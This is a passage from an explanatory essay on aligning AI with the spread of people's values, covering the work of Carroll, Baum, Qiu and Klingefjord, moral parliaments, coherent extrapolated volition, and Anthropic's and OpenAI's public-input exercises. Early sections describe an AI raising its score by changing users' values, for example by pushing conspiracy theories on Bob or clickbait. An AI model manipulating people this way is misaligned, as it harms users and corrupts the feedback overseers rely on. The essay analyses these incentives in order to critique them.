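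An AI with a fixed target can also change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

### A plot that follows people's changing values

Regular surveys would let the target change when people do, but an AI that has to match people's current values can succeed by changing either the world or the people. In the forum example, 55 members want a strictness of 2 and 45 want 8. If the AI's goal is to minimise the average distance from members' answers, the lowest distance it can reach by choosing a level is 2.70, with a strictness of 2. If it also persuades the 45 to want 2, the distance falls to 0.

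Changing people's values can raise an AI's score even when they object at first. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first time, the AI scores minus 100, judged by Bob's values at that moment. But seeing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later showing at plus 100. If doing nothing scores 0, the AI breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three. An AI that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it might still choose clickbait, which scores well at once and disappoints people later.

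Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring an AI when values can change, and found flaws in all of them. The table lists six of the eight.

| Whose values judge the AI's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Lock-in, or a life the person comes to hate |
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that people approve of afterwards |
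| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| One set that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to hold, all of which must rate the AI at least as highly as having no AI | May allow the AI to do nothing at all |

They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose values change, even without a theory of how to do it. This is somewhat reassuring for a personal assistant, but less so for an AI that affects a whole population, because a friend who gives bad advice harms one person and others can step in.

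The fourth row is probably the most natural repair, but once nearly everyone has interacted with an AI, nobody can survey people who haven't. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while they interact with an AI. If so, the problem is worse, because there may be no set of values unaffected by AI to go back to. A developer could instead penalise an AI for moving people far from the values they held before powerful AI existed. This would slow both manipulation and moral progress, and it would give one generation's prejudices a permanent advantage.

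### How people could move the plot

Other people also have reasons to change a distribution that a powerful AI obeys. Baum (2024) lists ways to do it in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions or draw group boundaries to suit themselves. Outsiders can hack the system, spread disinformation or forcibly assimilate people who disagree. They can also change who is in the population, by encouraging some groups to have children or by killing others.

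Baum imagines one country that spends its money on AI and another that spends its money on weapons. The first builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the survivors' values. Baum accepts that states may be reluctant to kill on this scale just to influence an AI, but thinks the stakes could be high enough to tempt them.

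Past killings are already part of the reason some values are under-represented in the distribution. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity if not for genocide. They also tend to give more weight than others to nonhumans and future generations, so even a perfectly accurate plot of everyone alive today would under-represent those values.

The distribution can also change without anyone intending it or changing their mind. If 60 people hold one value and 40 hold another, and the second group grows by 2% a year while the first stays the same size, the second value becomes more common after 21 years.

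A rule against all influence would be too broad. Baum counts ethics teaching and the campaign for women's suffrage as manipulation in this wide sense, and approves of both. So designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and the rules for whose values to count can't always provide one. If the AI counts all living adults, killing opponents breaks none of those rules, because the dead are no longer in the population. Baum concludes that the standard has to come from somewhere other than society's aggregate values.

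Asking people whether they endorse a change is a partial check. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* compares two meat-eaters who would both like to become vegans. One would be glad of the change afterwards, and the other would regret it. An AI should be more willing to help the first. But in what the post calls value drift, many small changes that each seem neutral at the time can leave a person with very different values. Comparing each year's survey only with the previous one would miss this, so researchers should also compare each survey with the first. Even then, the post acknowledges that its model can't distinguish the abolition of slavery from brainwashing, because in both cases people may approve of their new values once they have them.

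### Feedback through ordinary use

An AI can also change the distribution without having any reason to. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from those people again. Each user treats the model as an independent source, even though some of what it tells them repeats their own opinion.

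In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. Everyone also keeps collecting evidence of their own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group locks in a false estimate if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is roughly how much of the AI's confidence returns to it after one trip through the users. Each user takes on a share λ₂ of it, the AI takes back a share λ₁ of that, and there are N − 1 users. If the total is more than 1, the echo grows every round and eventually swamps the new evidence. With 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough. (That doesn't make lock-in certain for millions of users, since people tend to trust each opinion less as the group gets bigger.)

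Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model that repeatedly consulted an "authority", which only summarised the copies' own views. On all four topics the copies converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and copies of one model are probably more alike than people are.

The evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. It turned downwards after all three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically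 significant. Something else may also have changed at the same time as the models. The study gives developers a reason to watch for the loop, but it doesn't establish that language models are already making people's values more alike.

### What changes when the distribution is an input

If the distribution is an input rather than the goal, the AI has less to gain by changing the public's mind, because its success doesn't depend on agreeing with the public. This does less to solve the other problems. Propaganda can still be useful if the survey can affect anything. The feedback loop can also occur as long as people learn from the AI and developers learn from people, even if the AI has no goal.

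The main advantage of making the distribution an input is that something else can overrule it. Baum suggests a hybrid in which an AI mainly promotes welfare and follows society's values wherever that doesn't reduce welfare much. Under this rule, persuading a majority to approve of cruelty wouldn't be enough to make the AI cruel. But the designer would have to defend choosing welfare, which many people reject as the ultimate standard.

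### A range of acceptable answers

A distribution can help an AI decide which views to mention. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* uses "Overton window", a political term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable, to mean the set of reasonable answers to a question. The *Roadmap* counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. A response shows Overton pluralism if it covers all the reasonable answers. For example, a student who asks whether to report a friend for cheating would get arguments based on both fairness and loyalty.

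This includes the views of smaller groups, which giving only the most common answer would leave out, and small errors in the percentages usually won't matter. But someone has to decide how large a "significant" group is. In the toy plot, a threshold of 20% would leave out loyalty, at 18%, and a threshold of 15% would include it. A low threshold creates false balance by presenting a view that 3% of people hold as equal to one that 90% hold. The *Roadmap* suggests stating how much support or certainty each answer has, and an AI could use the percentages from the plot to do this.

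A more serious problem is that the *Roadmap* also counts an answer as correct, not merely reasonable, if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. By that standard, disapproval of interracial marriage would have counted as correct in many 1958 surveys. It would be safer to reserve "correct" for answers with conclusive evidence. The method also suits advice much better than action, because an AI that must either delete a file or keep it can't present both sides.

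### Seats in a moral parliament

When an AI does have to act, it could simulate bargaining between delegates who represent different values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a moral parliament in 2009, drawing on work with Toby Ord, for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates make deals and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

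A designer could instead assign the seats by survey share. In the toy plot, care would have 34 seats, freedom 26, fairness 22 and loyalty 18. Unlike a simple vote, this would let delegates trade votes. The loyalty delegates could support other groups on questions that hardly concern loyalty, in return for help on the few that matter most to them. In the society where 90 of 100 people approve of beating a minority, the delegates for the ten victims could offer their votes on everything else in exchange for stopping the beatings. That might work if enough of the 90 cared only mildly about the issue.

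Under majority voting, however, a value's power would not be proportional to its seats. Care can pass 50 votes with any one of the other three values, while those three can win without care only if they all agree. Freedom, with 26 seats, therefore has no more bargaining power than loyalty, with 18. Bostrom proposes that the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, so that every seat matters. The parliament then takes the option with the most votes.

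The delegates also need to know how much they care about each issue, or they can't judge which trades to accept. A survey in which people name one value doesn't measure this, so the AI would have to guess. Replacing credences with survey shares also changes the parliament's purpose from acting well under uncertainty about what is right to dividing influence among people who disagree.

### A starting point for extrapolation

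Coherent extrapolated volition uses present values mainly as a starting point. In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, an AI predicts what people would wish for if they knew more, could think faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had developed further together. It then acts where these predicted wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to account for how uncertain each prediction is, how much a person's wishes conflict, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. He also thought it should need much stronger agreement to take dramatic action than to warn people away from an action they would regret.

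The major advantage is that a common value can lose its influence if it rests on a mistake. Someone who supports the beatings because they believe lies about the minority would presumably withdraw that support after learning the truth. The counts in the original plot would matter only to the extent that people still disagreed after their mistakes were corrected.

But it is unclear what the procedure would produce, or whether it would produce a single answer, since the result may depend on what people learn first and whom they discuss it with. Small errors could also grow. If an error in predicting how a culture develops doubled every five years, an error of 1% would reach 64% after 30 years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI might infer what people would want with more information or more thought, but point out that some changes in preference don't leave anyone better informed. If a person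 moves to a city and comes to like the noise, knowing more facts doesn't determine whether the AI should go by their earlier taste or their later one.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that the approach treats people as black boxes, so nobody could inspect the values the AI had arrived at. This seems right, and it makes the approach a dangerous instruction to give a powerful AI. If the AI announced that humanity would, on reflection, want something that nearly everyone now opposes, people would have little way to tell whether it was mistaken. It would be safer to have an AI explain which facts or arguments it expects to change people's minds, and let them see whether it is right.

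Some evidence suggests that the public is open to AI that reflects on values. In the survey of 1,000 Americans in which company control ranked last, participants rated five kinds of instruction for a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. They rated both how the AI should work and how much they would trust it. Telling the AI to consider many possible outcomes and choose the one it believes best for society did well for all three. Following the user's own values also did well, except for the government adviser. Instructions that involved reflection generally did better than those that didn't.

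The researchers took this as support for procedures that develop better values instead of locking in present ones. The survey's wording makes that support look stronger than it is. It described the AI as extremely wise, and "the best societal outcome" is hard to oppose when "best" is left undefined. People who accept that instruction might still object to a particular conclusion once they see it.

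### Only what nearly everyone shares

An AI could avoid most disputes by using only the part of the distribution on which people agree. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley (2025) proposes a version of this as an alternative to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He would define human values as the preferences and moral intuitions that evolution gave nearly all humans, such as a sense of fairness and a strong objection to everyone being killed.

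These shared values give the AI a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose the possible outcomes are a free society, an orderly society and human extinction. Almost everyone ranks both societies above extinction, but people disagree about which society is better. The AI may then aim for either society but not for extinction. More generally, it may use any complete ranking that doesn't contradict the shared one.

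Requiring high agreement also protects against circular majorities. With a bare majority on each pair, three options are enough for a cycle. If the AI ranks one option above another only when at least 95% of people agree, a cycle needs at least 20 options. Each person with a consistent ranking must disagree with at least one step in the cycle. If no more than 5% disagree with any step, it takes at least 20 steps to account for everybody.

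A commenter on Dearnaley's proposal objects that politics looks "more like 50-50" on questions that people can't each settle for themselves. Dearnaley accepts that the definition gives no answer where people disagree, and thinks this leaves societies room to suit their own circumstances. This is a good answer if the AI has to avoid catastrophes, but not if it has to write a tax policy, because on most political questions it would need another rule to choose among the options the shared values allow.

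Shared values can also be bad. The commenter points out that loyalty to one's own tribe and the desire to dominate others are as much a part of human nature as fairness is. Dearnaley replies that in a world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. That may well be true, but here Dearnaley is correcting an evolved value by reasoning about its consequences, not just reporting what people share. Dearnaley treats the taste for sugar and fat similarly, since nearly everyone has it and it now makes many people ill. For such cases, Dearnaley proposes asking what people would want if they knew more, though perhaps without extrapolating very far.

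### Material for deliberation

People could do the reflecting themselves, with the distribution as material to discuss. Klingefjord and colleagues tested one way to organise this with 500 Americans chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The questions concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

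The process had four steps:

1. A chatbot asked each person what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own life.
2. It summarised the answers on a "values card". A card might tell an AI to look for people in the girl's life who have more experience, for example.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser.
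4. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result is a moral graph.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with something else important.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method that Google first used for web pages. The ranking is based on a hypothetical person who starts at a random value and usually follows an arrow to a wiser one, but sometimes jumps to a random value. The more time this person would spend at a value, the higher it ranks. Suppose participants judge A wiser than each of three other values, and D wiser than A. With the usual 85% chance of following an arrow, the results are as follows.

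| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 38% |
| A | 3 | 34% |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 9% |

D ranks first, even though only one arrow points to it, because that arrow comes from a highly ranked value. If values were ranked by their number of arrows, A would be first.

In the study, 97% of participants completed a values card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. Among women who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a ranking by votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the graph can be used to identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand.

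This is a promising sign, but a small one, because it depends on one value from about 13 people. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations with such women, and 22% of them produced that value. Each participant judged three stories, which gives about 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. The stories are a bigger concern. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one so that the change of value would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants may have agreed partly because the stories were persuasive. A fair test would include stories in which the same person moves in the opposite direction.

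The graph still relies on counting. It counts how many people think one value improves on another, rather than how many hold each value, and a majority decides each arrow. Comparing values is probably better, because it lets people recognise a value they hadn't thought of. But if most participants shared a prejudice, they could judge the prejudiced value to be the wiser one.

### How developers have used public input

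For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans submit 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The process favoured statements that had support across different groups of voters. One way to do this is to multiply the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300. If 80% of each group support a statement, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If another statement has the support of everyone in the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one, it scores 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40, even though it has more supporters overall (82% compared with 80%).

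This protects the smaller group, but it also removes the disagreements. One proposed principle put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither was popular enough with both groups to be included. Klingefjord and colleagues, who designed the moral graph as a rival method, complain that the surviving statements are often too vague to guide a model, such as an instruction to pick the response with "the most good qualities". About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on a standard test of social stereotypes than one trained on Anthropic's list, and about equally capable.

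OpenAI worked in the opposite direction in 2025, starting with its own rules, the Model Spec, and looking for places where the public's rankings disagreed with them. This method is better at finding specific problems because people judge actual answers instead of slogans, but it can only find problems in the cases OpenAI thought to ask about. Anthropic's 2026 interviews with Claude users were far larger and let people raise their own topics. However, participants described their hopes for AI and did not vote on rules for Claude.

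In all three exercises, the distribution was an input to the company's decisions more than to the AI's. This lets people notice a manipulated or mistaken result before it reaches a model. But it also lets a company adopt the findings it likes and find reasons to set aside the rest. A company could make this harder by announcing, before it collects any answers, which results would lead it to change its rules, and by publishing its reasons if it then decides not to change them.
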